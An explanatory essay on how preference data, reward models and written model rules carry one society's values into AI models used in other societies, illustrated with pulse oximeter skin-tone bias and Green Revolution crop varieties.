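# When Value Specifications Trained in One Society Are Deployed in Another

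## What a value specification is and how a society enters it

A value specification is the material used in training to show an AI model which behaviour is better. It can consist of ratings of answers, example answers, written rules, or a mix of them. Particular people in particular places make it, but people almost everywhere use the finished model. The source society is the population whose members, texts and institutions shaped the specification, and a target society is a population that uses the model. The difference between the two hardly matters for some requests but determines what a good answer is for others.

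In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three commercial models a request for advice from someone whose family had introduced them to a possible spouse. The possible spouse is educated, financially stable and from a respected family, but the person asking feels no emotional connection. Their own family says that feelings grow after commitment, and has already begun to make plans.

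One reply might tell the writer that the decision is theirs alone and offer wording for a calm refusal. Another might suggest a few more meetings, then talking to an uncle whom the parents respect and who can raise the doubts without an open quarrel. A judge who thinks of marriage as an agreement between two people will probably prefer the first reply, while one who thinks of it as a tie between two families may find the refusal reckless and prefer the second. Both replies are fluent, accurate and safe, and neither judge has misread them, so which reply is "best" depends on who is judging.

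Jeripity Venkata posed ten dilemmas of this sort to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, writing as users from ten countries, and had two other AI models score the 840 replies. One of the scoring models rated the replies' emphasis on personal autonomy at about 4.6 out of 5, and the emphasis was high for every model and every kind of dilemma. The study also compared the advice with local opinion in the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. The advice was more individualist than local opinion in nine of the ten countries and less individualist in Japan.

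There is little reason to trust the sizes of those gaps. On the survey item used as a proxy for arranged marriage (the paper labels it as attitudes to divorce), Nigeria scores exactly 1 and Japan exactly 5, the two ends of the scale. A national average can be at either end only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. The figures therefore probably show how each country ranks among others, and if so, subtracting them from a score for a chatbot's advice means little. The finding about autonomy does not depend on the survey, but it relies on an AI judge that may lean the same way as the models it scored. It also does not show how the models acquired that leaning in training.

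### From raw text to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and for the larger model, building the base model took about 47 of the 56 days of training. A base model, the product of this stage, continues the text it is given. Given the marriage question, it might well add three more questions like it, as on a forum page.

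Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to imitate example answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe an early and influential version at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned a model on example answers to some 13,000 prompts (the text that users send). Other models now write many of the examples. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced older models' answers with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

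In the comparison stage, which follows imitation, Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor between four and nine model-written answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The people who make these choices are called raters, the answers they compare are candidate answers, and the record of their choices is preference data.

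A reward model is a model trained on preference data to give any answer a score that stands in for human judgement. The link between scores and choices is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so a score means nothing by itself. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If seven raters in ten prefer the calm refusal over the respected-uncle answer, the best fit gives the refusal a lead of ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points. The formula has no term for who the rater was.

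In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, to keep training from exploiting quirks in the scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves a similar result without a separate reward model by training directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

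Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, replaces the reward model with a fixed rule-based check. Such a check can verify a calculation but can't judge a quarrel over a marriage. The order of the training stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists OLMo 2, which goes from SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning, and the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, which has reinforcement learning before DPO.

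Some developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does this with rules and worked examples, and the company trains its models towards it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text to the spec, and staff from many departments review it. The models still fail to follow it fairly often. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

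### Where a society gets in

A society can enter this sequence at seven points, and the earliest is the pretraining text. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) prompted the base model of Tulu 3, another open model, with "If you want a good web browser, I recommend", and it named Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. When the prompt was "A well-known web browser is", it named Chrome in 10. So a base model has leanings about what to recommend before any rater has seen it, and some of these carry over into reward models, because developers build those from pretrained models too.

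Somebody also has to choose the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues used prompts that were over 96% English, most of them from customers on a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees. Of the 259,922 preference prompts for the conversational version of Olmo 3, 6,523 come from the one source labelled multilingual. By contrast, native speakers wrote many of the prompts and did all the rating for *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian preference dataset.

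Raters can reward only what appears in the candidate answers. If none of the answers mentions the uncle, raters can't choose one that does, and answers from current models tend to resemble one another. In some pipelines, raters don't compare the answers at all. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the make-up of Olmo 3's preference pairs. In 125,000 of them, a rule marks an answer from a large Qwen model (Qwen is a Chinese family of models) as better than one from a tiny Qwen model.

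Raters are the most obvious way for a society's values to enter a specification, but their nationalities are a poor guide to which values do. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The researchers had selected contractors partly for agreement with their own rankings, so a Bangladeshi rater whose rankings differed greatly from those of OpenAI's staff was less likely to be hired. The rater may also be a model, as when GPT-4.1 judged a further 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs.

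Human and AI raters both work from instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used almost the same guideline for its AI raters as for its human ones. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a Japanese model, lists the AI rater's criteria as usefulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and specificity. The list doesn't include tact or regard for elders, so a rater in Tokyo using it would have no more reason to reward them than a rater in Texas would.

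Written rules carry their own assumptions. In one example from the Model Spec, a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. The approved reply begins by saying that only the user can decide, and OpenAI commends it for supporting autonomy in big life decisions. The rejected reply tells the user to leave him. This guidance restrains a pushy model in any country, but it also assumes that the decision belongs to one person. Elsewhere, OpenAI asks the model to respect local institutions and to describe differing cultural perspectives on moral questions without taking a stance. But it has also promised that localization in its own consumer products will never override any rule above the lowest level of authority, unless the law requires it.

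Averaging is the last way a society enters a value specification, and the easiest to overlook. Raters in the OpenAI project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons went to a single rater to save money, so the data seldom show where people disagreed. Training can then exaggerate the majority's preference. In the earlier example, seven raters in ten preferred refusal. If the SFT model gives both kinds of advice equally often, RLHF in theory makes the odds of the refusal advice to the uncle advice (7/3)^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the SFT model. With β at 1, the model reproduces the raters' split of seven to three. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to one, and users will almost never see the advice that three raters in ten preferred.

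None of this requires preference data about marriage. Parikh followed three open models through their training and asked at each stage which brand they would pick from a short list. At the DPO stage, their choices moved 11 to 24 percentage points towards the brands that language models generally recommend. Yet in a search of 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3, the chosen answer named such a brand only three times. Parikh suspects that the models acting as judges pass on their own brand preferences, but the direct evidence is thin. In Tulu 3, whose pairs were judged only by GPT-4o, picks moved 8 points towards GPT-4o's favourites, with an interval from 2 to 14, and Parikh had to use a later release of GPT-4o than the one that did the judging. It is also unclear whether attitudes to parents spread as easily as brand preferences. Still, searching the preference data for a topic is not enough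 to show that training left the model's views on it unchanged.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A measurement mismatch occurs when the same signal indicates something different in the target society. Suppose the writer asks for help with a message to their parents, and the model drafts one in a relaxed, first-name tone. Raters in the source society took that tone as a sign of warmth, but where titles and kinship terms mark respect, the parents will take it as a sign of contempt. Raters, writer and parents may all want a warm and respectful message, but the tone is no longer evidence of one. *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of models on simulated conversations in East and Southeast Asia, treats forms of address and apology as dependent on status, closeness and unspoken rules.

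In a circumstance mismatch, people want the same things, but facts that the specification relied on do not hold. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026) includes a reply from Llama 4 Maverick suggesting that a user in conflict with parents and a brother talk to a trusted friend or a professional counselor. This is sensible where counselors exist and the user can afford one. In a district with no counselors, half of the suggestion is useless, even to a user who would gladly see one.

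A value mismatch means that people in the two societies rank the same outcomes differently. Everyone understands the advice and can choose any of the options, but one population would rather someone refuse a match and face a year of silence from their parents, while the other would rather they accept a match that lacks affection.

Measurement and circumstance mismatches are failures by the specification's own aims. A developer who learns what the tone conveyed, or that the nearest counselor is a day's journey away, has reason to call the answer a mistake. A value mismatch is a disagreement about the aims, so a developer can look at the same evidence and stand by the answer. LaCroix (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. A system may pursue a poor stand-in for its intended goal, or its overseers may lack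 information about what it does. Even if both problems are fixed, it can serve one group's goals at the expense of another's. OpenAI acknowledges that what "helpful and safe" means in its own rules rests on value judgements, which a more intelligent model would not settle.

People within a target society also disagree with each other. The user who asked for help with the arranged match belongs to that society, and so do the parents. A model tuned to the national average might side with the parents against the user, so closing the gap between the model's answers and a national survey does not automatically help that user.

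The three kinds are also hard to tell apart from outside, because each can produce the same low marks. Suppose users in one place give the advice about a counselor low marks. There may be no counselor nearby, in which case a list of local services would fix the answer. The word "counselor" may suggest madness there, in which case a different word would be enough. Or users may believe that a family's quarrels should stay inside the family, in which case neither local facts nor better wording would make them agree with the raters.

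## Pulse oximeters: one calibration for all skin tones

A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip, shines light through it and displays an estimate of how much oxygen the blood is carrying. On dark skin, many models display a figure that is slightly too high. Patients, nurses and manufacturers all want an accurate number, so the mismatch is mainly one of measurement. The same light signal indicates less oxygen in one person than in another. The error is also easier to prove than a bad answer about an arranged marriage, because a blood sample from an artery shows the true value.

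Most of the evidence compares groups of patients within one country, usually the United States or England. This evidence shows that a calibration can fail across populations, but it does not establish that calibrations fail between societies as such.

### How light becomes a percentage

Takuo Aoyagi, an engineer at the Japanese company Nihon Kohden, first presented the pulse oximeter in Osaka in 1974 (Quaresima, Ferrari and Scholkmann, 2024, *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*). The device clips onto a finger and shines red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 940) into it, and a sensor measures how much of each gets through. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is bright red with oxygen. Without oxygen it is darker because it absorbs far more red light. The relative amounts of red and infrared light that reach the sensor therefore indicate the oxygen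 saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen.

Skin, bone and veins absorb light as well, so the device uses the pulse to pick out the arteries. Each heartbeat pushes extra blood into the finger, and the light at the sensor dips. For each colour, the device divides the size of the dip by the steady level of light. It then divides the red result by the infrared one:

R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

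If skin dimmed each colour by a fixed fraction, it would dim the pulsing and steady parts equally, and its effect would cancel out. So designers had some reason to think that skin would not matter.

The last step turns R into a percentage. Quaresima and colleagues explain that the conversion comes from experiment and differs between devices. Healthy volunteers breathe air with less and less oxygen until their saturation falls to about 70%. At each stage, researchers draw arterial blood and record its true saturation beside the value of R. A curve through these pairs becomes the device's lookup table. A common textbook approximation is saturation = 110 − 25R, so an R of 0.64 gives 94% and an R of 0.72 gives 92%.

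That table treats all skin tones alike because its only input is R. The Bradley–Terry formula likewise has no input for the rater. If most of the volunteers had light skin, the oximeter applies a calibration based mostly on light skin to everyone.

*Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on Hampshire pigs, which have both dark and light patches of skin. The results suggest why the same R might correspond to a different oxygen level on dark skin. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs more red light than infrared, and it also scatters light, so the cancellation is imperfect. On the dark patches, the red signal responded less to a fall in oxygen. R would then rise too little as oxygen fell, and an oximeter using a table fitted on light skin would display too high a reading. The team built its own device,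 which measured reflected light, so the experiment supports the mechanism but can't show how large the error is in a commercial finger clip.

### From the first warning to the pandemic

Two American lung specialists, Martin Tobin and Amal Jubran, reported the problem in 1990, a few years after oximeters came into general use. They were studying what reading doctors should aim for in patients on ventilators. Tobin and Jubran (2022), in *Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias*, recall that a target of 92% ensured a safe level of oxygen in 91.7% of their White patients but only 50% of their Black patients. The algorithms are trade secrets, but they inferred that manufacturers had calibrated the devices largely on White people. They asked manufacturers to collect data from Black patients and improve the calibration. They knew of no manufacturer that tried to put an adjusted algorithm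 into its devices in the next 31 years.

Patients on ventilators are very ill, and illness can also disturb the readings. Laboratory studies avoid this problem by testing healthy volunteers. In 2005, Bickler and colleagues found that some oximeters overestimated saturation in volunteers with dark skin (described in Barker and Wilson, 2022, *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*). Two years later, the same group found that the error was largest when true saturation was below 80%.

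The COVID-19 pandemic made the question urgent because many people were using oximeters at home to decide whether to seek help. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests from American hospital patients. When the oximeter read 92% to 96%, which would usually reassure a doctor, true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of cases for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients.

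Studies based on hospital records have weaknesses, however. Barker and Wilson point out that these studies pooled devices from many manufacturers and accepted blood samples taken up to five or even ten minutes before or after the oximeter reading, long enough for a patient's oxygen level to change. Staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews oximeters before sale, raised similar problems at its *Anesthesiology and Respiratory Therapy Devices Panel Meeting* (2024).

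The records also usually list race rather than skin tone, and race is a rough guide to skin tone. Researchers from San Francisco told the FDA's panel that skin tones in their patients overlapped across racial groups. Barker and Wilson also cite a study of COVID-19 patients with true saturations of 85% to 89%. Oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of 5.8 points in Asian patients, 3.9 in Black patients and 2.4 in White patients. Skin tone alone would probably not produce that order.

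### The EXAKT study

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, describe EXAKT, a publicly funded study that avoids most of these weaknesses. They recruited 903 critically ill adults in 24 English intensive care units between 2022 and 2024, deliberately including a high proportion of people with darker skin. They tested five low-cost fingertip models that the National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to COVID-19 patients for use at home. Immediately before a routine blood sample from an artery, staff took readings from two of the models on the patient's fingers. This produced 11,018 readings, each paired with the true value from the blood sample.

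The researchers measured skin tone on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures colour. They converted the result into an angle that runs from above 55° for very light skin to below −30° for dark skin. They mainly compare a patient at 46° with one at −44°, the midpoints of the light-skinned and dark-skinned groups.

At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the model. The NHS had told people at home to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or below, so even a small difference could put a reading on the wrong side of a threshold. When true saturation was 92% or lower, the five models showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin. Depending on the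 model, these misleading readings were 2.3 to 7.1 times as common for dark skin.

False alarms, by contrast, were less common on dark skin. All five models tended to read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high, so an upward shift made readings less accurate at low oxygen but could make them more accurate at high oxygen. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple claim that oximeters work worse on dark skin. For a patient at home, though, a false alarm may mean an unnecessary trip to hospital, while a missed case may mean that treatment starts too late.

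The choice of model mattered as much as skin tone. The model that did best on dark skin missed 7.6% of cases, compared with 26.9% for the model that did worst on light skin. But models that missed few cases tended to do so by reading low for everyone, and they raised more false alarms.

These percentages may not hold for people at home. Critically ill patients often have poor blood flow in their fingers, which makes the error on dark skin worse. EXAKT also did not test the more expensive monitors that hospitals use.

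### Why an error of a point or two matters

These numbers are illustrative, not data from EXAKT. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 92% and the alarm goes off at readings of 94% or below. Readings are normally distributed around their average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points.

If the device reads 0.5 points too high on average, the readings centre on 92.5. The alarm line is 1.5 points higher, or 0.75 standard deviations, and about 23% of a bell curve lies beyond that, so the device misses about 23% of cases. If it reads 2.0 points too high, the readings centre on the alarm line, 94, and it misses 50%. The two errors differ by 1.5 points, the largest average gap between skin tones in EXAKT.

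Now consider how manufacturers report accuracy. The standard measure is A_rms, or accuracy root mean square. It squares every difference between a reading and the true value, averages the squares and takes the square root. In this illustration it works out as follows:

A_rms = √(average error² + spread²)

The table gives A_rms, the missed-case rate and the false-alarm rate for four average errors. The false-alarm rates are for a patient whose true saturation is 96%, and for simplicity they use the same average error as at 92%.

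| Average error (points) | Low oxygen missed, true value 92% | False alarms, true value 96% | A_rms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 11% | 2.06 |
| 1.1 | 33% | 6% | 2.28 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 4% | 2.50 |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% | 2.83 |

The FDA's limit for A_rms is 3 points, so a device with any of these errors would pass. Combining groups hides the problem further. Suppose a manufacturer tests ten people, eight with an average error of 0.5 and two with an average error of 2.0. The overall A_rms is 2.24, barely above the figure for the first group alone, even though the device misses half of the low readings in the second group.

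EXAKT found this in real readings. A_rms showed no clear and consistent pattern across skin tones because it mostly reflects random scatter, but rates of missed cases differed several-fold. An average accuracy figure can hide a serious error for one group. A reward model's overall rate of agreement with raters is also an average, and it can be high even if the model is usually wrong about what a small group prefers.

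A different alarm line would help some patients. In the illustration, raising the line from 94 to 95.5 for the person with the 2.0-point error lowers missed cases back to 23%. In practice, the right correction depends on the model, the skin tone and the true saturation, so Martin and colleagues could not offer one rule for all devices. They also found that the models tended to distinguish low from adequate oxygen less well on dark skin, whatever the threshold. Correcting the average error would therefore probably not close the whole gap.

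### Devices with little bias

Some studies have found almost no difference between skin tones. Barker and Wilson, who were the chief science officer and chief medical officer of the American oximeter manufacturer Masimo, examined data from 75 healthy volunteers, 39 Black and 36 White. Masimo had lowered the volunteers' oxygen levels in its own laboratory. Its oximeter read an average of 0.20 points too low for the Black volunteers and 0.05 points too low for the White ones. Hidden low oxygen of the kind Sjoding and colleagues had counted occurred in none of the readings from Black volunteers and 0.2% of those from White volunteers.

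Khanna, Beard and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for GE HealthCare, studied one of the company's sensors in *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults*. They pooled 10,800 readings from 131 healthy volunteers. The largest difference in average error between the dark-skinned and light-skinned groups was 0.28 points, at saturations of 70% to 80%.

The authors' employers had an interest in these results, but there are also good technical reasons, including calibration, why the findings differ from EXAKT's. Masimo says it used nearly equal numbers of dark-skinned and light-skinned people both to calibrate its algorithm and to check it, which is close to what Tobin and Jubran asked for in 1990. GE HealthCare says it developed its sensor with data from people with a wide range of skin tones. Both companies also describe hardware that adjusts the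 light to suit the finger.

Blood flow is another likely reason. Healthy volunteers usually have a strong pulse in their fingers, and Khanna and colleagues excluded readings with very low blood flow. They acknowledge that results from healthy people may not apply to hospital patients. Barker and Wilson themselves cite a 2017 study of infants with low oxygen, in which a Masimo monitor's average error differed by 1.4 points between dark-skinned and light-skinned infants. That gap was smaller than the 2.4 points for a competitor's device, but about as large as the largest in EXAKT.

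But some devices are inaccurate even when blood flow is good. Martin and colleagues describe a laboratory study of 11 fingertip oximeters on healthy volunteers, in which nine performed worse on the darkest skin. They also cite two large patient studies with conflicting results. One found a larger error on darker skin among 394 people in intensive care, while the other found no effect among 400 hospital patients in Australia and New Zealand. Both relied on subjective judgements of skin tone.

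These results suggest that better design and broader calibration can remove much of the error. Neither company's study shows that the error also disappears in very sick patients, who most need an accurate reading.

### What regulators ask for

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing an oximeter on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Barker and Wilson give the rule as two people or 15% of the group. Two people are too few to reveal a difference of about a point between groups. The international standard for oximeters also requires only 10 people, has no rule about skin tone, and uses A_rms as its only measure of accuracy.

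At its advisory meeting in February 2024, the FDA proposed raising the minimum to 24 people. The panel's consumer representative, Rachel Brummert, asked why the number was so low. An FDA statistician replied that 24 would be enough to assess a device whose A_rms was expected to be 2.5 points or less.

By January 2025 the recommended minimum had grown to 150 healthy volunteers. The FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends sorting them into three groups with the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades, and having at least a quarter of the volunteers in each group. The FDA also wants researchers to measure skin colour with an instrument, and at least half of the darkest group should have an angle of −50° or lower. Skin at −50° is darker than that of the typical dark-skinned patient in EXAKT.

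The draft keeps the limit of 3 points for A_rms but adds a limit on differences between groups. When true saturation is above 85%, the average error should differ by less than 1.5 points between any two of the three groups and across a 100° range of skin tone. At saturations from 70% to 85%, the limit on these differences is 3.5 points.

Martin and colleagues consider this too lenient, because 1.5 points is at the upper end of the gaps they found, and those gaps led to large differences in missed cases. The draft is somewhat stricter than that comparison implies, because a manufacturer must show with statistical confidence that the gap is below the limit. A device with a true gap of exactly 1.5 points would usually fail, but one with a true gap of 1.0 point might still pass. In the illustration above, an extra 1.0 point raises missed cases from 23% to 40%.

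By contrast, two industry groups argue that the FDA's draft departs from the international standard, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. One of them, AdvaMed, also says that the FDA has not justified the extra testing.

The guidance is still a draft. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed it as "under construction", outside both lists of priorities. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that finishing it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027. Until the FDA finishes it, the 2013 guidance stands. The final version will not be binding either, since manufacturers may take another approach that satisfies the law.

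Some manufacturers now advertise consistency across skin tones. Medtronic has FDA clearance for a new processor that it says supports more consistent readings across diverse patients. Philips received clearance in July 2026 for a sensor with an A_rms of 1.6 points across diverse skin tones (Pennic, 2026, *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*). A lower A_rms leaves less room for a large error in any one group. But to know how often the sensor would miss low oxygen in patients with dark skin, a hospital would need results for those patients at the readings where doctors make decisions.

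## Green Revolution crops: seeds bred for other fields

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding crop varieties, mainly wheat and rice, through developing countries from the mid-1960s. William Gaud, head of the US Agency for International Development, coined the name in a March 1968 speech, according to Wikipedia's *Green Revolution*. The new seeds greatly increased harvests in parts of Asia and Latin America. They helped farmers much less when their land, crops or money differed from what the breeders had planned for, especially in sub-Saharan Africa.

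Where the seeds fell short of expectations, the cause was mostly a circumstance mismatch. Breeders and farmers both wanted bigger harvests, but many farmers lacked the water and fertilizer that the seeds needed. Economists have also followed seeds from the countries that bred them to the countries that planted them, which provides cross-country evidence that the oximeter studies lack.

### A short plant and what it needed

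Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. With a lot of fertilizer, their heads grow heavy and the stalks tend to topple. Breeders solved this by developing semi-dwarf varieties, which are shorter and have stiffer stems. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) explains that a semi-dwarf plant puts more of its energy into grain and less into stalk and leaves. It can also stay upright under a heavy head, so the farmer can fertilize it heavily.

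A few international centres did most of the early breeding. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, had paid for wheat research in Mexico since the 1940s, and the programme's lead scientist, Norman Borlaug, took semi-dwarf seeds to India in 1963. The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), founded in the Philippines in 1960, released its first high-yielding rice in 1965. In its early years IRRI averaged more than 2,500 crosses between rice plants a year, while India's national programme had been making a few dozen.

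The centres made their varieties freely available, and farmers could save the seed and pass it on to neighbours. By the late 1970s, the new wheats covered about two-thirds of the wheat land in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan.

But to match the breeders' harvests, farmers also needed fertilizer, a reliable water supply and some way to control pests. Farmers pay for these things before planting and earn nothing until after the harvest, so most small farmers would need credit too. The price of grain then had to be high enough for them to repay the loan. Governments that wanted the new wheat to succeed invested in irrigation and fertilizer and expanded their extension services, which advise farmers on new methods.

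### Trial fields as the standard

Breeders judged varieties on research fields, where staff supplied water, drainage, fertilizer and pest control. According to Baranski and Ollenburger's *How to Improve the Social Benefits of Agricultural Research* (2020), the thinking was that international centres would develop technology that worked everywhere, national agencies would adjust it where necessary, and farmers would make their fields as much like the research fields as they could. When a farm differed from a research field, researchers took the difference as evidence of poor farming, so they blamed the farmer rather than the seed for a bad harvest on a dry plot.

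A trial on a well-supplied research field doesn't measure the risk of going hungry in a bad season. In an invented example, variety A yields 5 tonnes per hectare with plenty of water and fertilizer but 0.8 without them, while variety B yields 3 with them and 1.5 without. The trial would correctly rank A far ahead for any farm with similar conditions. A also has the higher average yield for a farmer who can expect enough water and fertilizer in more than about one season in four. But a family that needs a tonne per hectare to eat would go hungry in every bad season with A, so it might sensibly keep planting B.

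Real varieties do not always change places like this. Gollin and colleagues cite research in which modern varieties typically yielded at least 50% more than traditional ones with the same inputs. Many poor farmers would have gained from the seed alone. But breeders claimed more for the most famous varieties, Borlaug's wheats, which grew well in Latin America, India, Pakistan and parts of Africa and the Middle East. They called these wheats "broadly adapted". Baranski and Ollenburger object that this was true only with good irrigation and plenty of fertilizer. The tests had covered many latitudes but few kinds of farm.

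Yield trials also don't measure what happens around the plant. Baranski and Ollenburger describe a rice variety that farmers cannot thresh by hand in a place with no threshing machines. They also describe a sorghum hybrid that ripens a few weeks before the local varieties, so birds from across the area come to feed on the one ripe field.

Donors often used adoption figures as proof of success, but these figures could hide such failures. A farmer might count as an adopter after planting a 10-by-10-metre plot under researchers' supervision, perhaps with free fertilizer, and might still be counted after going back to the old variety a year later. Farmers also had few ways to make suppliers respond. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog argues that mismatched seeds are a particular problem where breeders face little competition, because breeders can ignore differences between farmers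 without losing business.

### How much the seeds achieved

The gains were still very large. To measure them, Gollin and colleagues had to separate the effect of the seeds from everything else that changed in developing countries after 1965. They used differences in when the international centres released improved varieties of each crop. Improved wheat, rice and maize came in the mid-1960s, sorghum and millet saw little progress until the 1980s, and improved varieties of most root crops came later still. A few minor crops, such as quinoa and fonio, never had a serious breeding programme.

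Within each country, the researchers compared crops that already had improved varieties with crops that did not. A drought or a better government affects all of a country's crops, so it has little effect on this comparison. Before the release of improved varieties, yields of the two groups followed the same trend. Ten years after a release, yields of the improved crop were on average 9% higher than they would otherwise have been, and after 40 years they were 75% higher. The increase was slow because farmers adopted the seeds gradually and breeders kept improving them.

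Gollin and colleagues then weighted each crop's gain by its share of a country's harvest before the Green Revolution. On this measure, the new varieties had raised food-crop yields by 44% in the average developing country by 2010. They next compared countries whose traditional crops had gained a lot with those whose crops had gained little. They estimate that a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have left income per person in the developing world 17% lower in 2010.

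Fewer children died as well. In a country where half the population worked in agriculture, a 1% rise in yields lowered infant mortality by about 1%, roughly twice the effect on adult mortality. Birth rates fell enough to outweigh the lives saved, so population growth slowed.

The yield estimates are more secure than the income estimates. Many countries that depended on rice and wheat were in Asia, and some, such as South Korea, industrialized rapidly for reasons that may have had little to do with seeds. Gollin and colleagues found no significant difference in growth before 1965 between countries that grew mainly wheat, rice and maize and those that did not. This makes a difference in starting conditions less likely, but does not rule out a later cause that favoured the same countries.

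Baranski and Ollenburger take a much less favourable view. They point out that India's food production had been rising for more than 15 years before its farmers took up the new wheat in 1967, and they argue that the Green Revolution did little to reduce food insecurity and made rural inequality worse. The earlier rise in India is a good reason not to credit the seeds with the whole increase. It is a weaker objection to the findings of Gollin and colleagues, who compared crops with and without improved varieties, not India before and after 1967.

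Inequality is harder to judge from national figures. A country's average yield could rise 44% even if farmers with irrigation gained much more and their neighbours gained nothing. The fall in infant mortality suggests, though, that the benefits spread beyond prosperous farmers. They may have spread through cheaper food. Gollin and colleagues found some evidence, from limited data, that a crop's price fell after improved varieties came out. Lower prices would help people who buy grain but hurt farmers who sell it and don't have the improved seed.

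### Why sub-Saharan Africa gained late

Much of a country's gain depended on what it already grew. Scientists in rich countries had been working on wheat, rice and maize for decades, so the international centres could start with the best lines from North America, Europe and Japan. Breeders had to do far more groundwork on sorghum, millet and cassava, which are staples in large parts of Africa, because sorghum and millet were minor crops in rich countries and cassava is a tropical root. Gollin and colleagues found only modest gains from sorghum and millet even after improved varieties appeared.

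African farmers also had fewer of the inputs that the package depended on. Almost all farmers in West, Central and East Africa rely on rain, and fertilizer use is low in most of the continent. Irrigation can make up for low rainfall, and fertilizer can partly make up for worn-out soil, so together they make fields more alike and allow one variety to do well across them. Without those inputs, a variety that suits one farm may fail on the next.

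These differences can be very local. Baranski and Ollenburger cite a study of 2,000 soybean trials on farms in ten African countries, in which yields varied more from field to field than from country to country or year to year. In a second study of 372 trials on farms in Mali, the results of new methods depended on the previous crop and on the soil type, as the farmers classified it. A farmer could use such information to decide what to plant where, but it is useless for choosing a universal variety. A national average, or a variety bred for "African conditions", may therefore fit a particular African farm badly.

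Breeding did move closer to these farmers. In 1967, donors set up the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture in Ibadan, Nigeria, and a similar centre in Cali, Colombia, to work on additional crops and growing conditions. Root crops took much longer to improve than wheat. But once improved roots and tubers came out, their yields across the developing world grew about 70% as fast as those of improved cereals. Nigerian farmers, for example, took up improved cassava. Breeders had earlier offered African farmers little that suited their crops and fields, which explains the poor results of the early decades better than resistance to new seed does.

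### Pests as a measure of mismatch

Economists call a technology inappropriate if it suits the conditions of the country that developed it but works less well elsewhere. If technology is inappropriate, a gap between rich and poor countries will remain even when everyone can get the newest version for free. Many economists have taken the more hopeful view that new technology is useful almost everywhere, so poor countries will catch up as it spreads. The idea of inappropriate technology has been prominent since the 1960s, but it is hard to test because researchers need a way to measure how well a technology fits a place.

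Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, solved this problem by studying crop pests and pathogens, the insects, fungi, viruses and other organisms that attack plants. Breeders and chemical companies work hard to defeat particular species, each of which lives in only some countries and attacks only some crops. Species names also appear in patents, which makes it possible to measure how much research each species receives.

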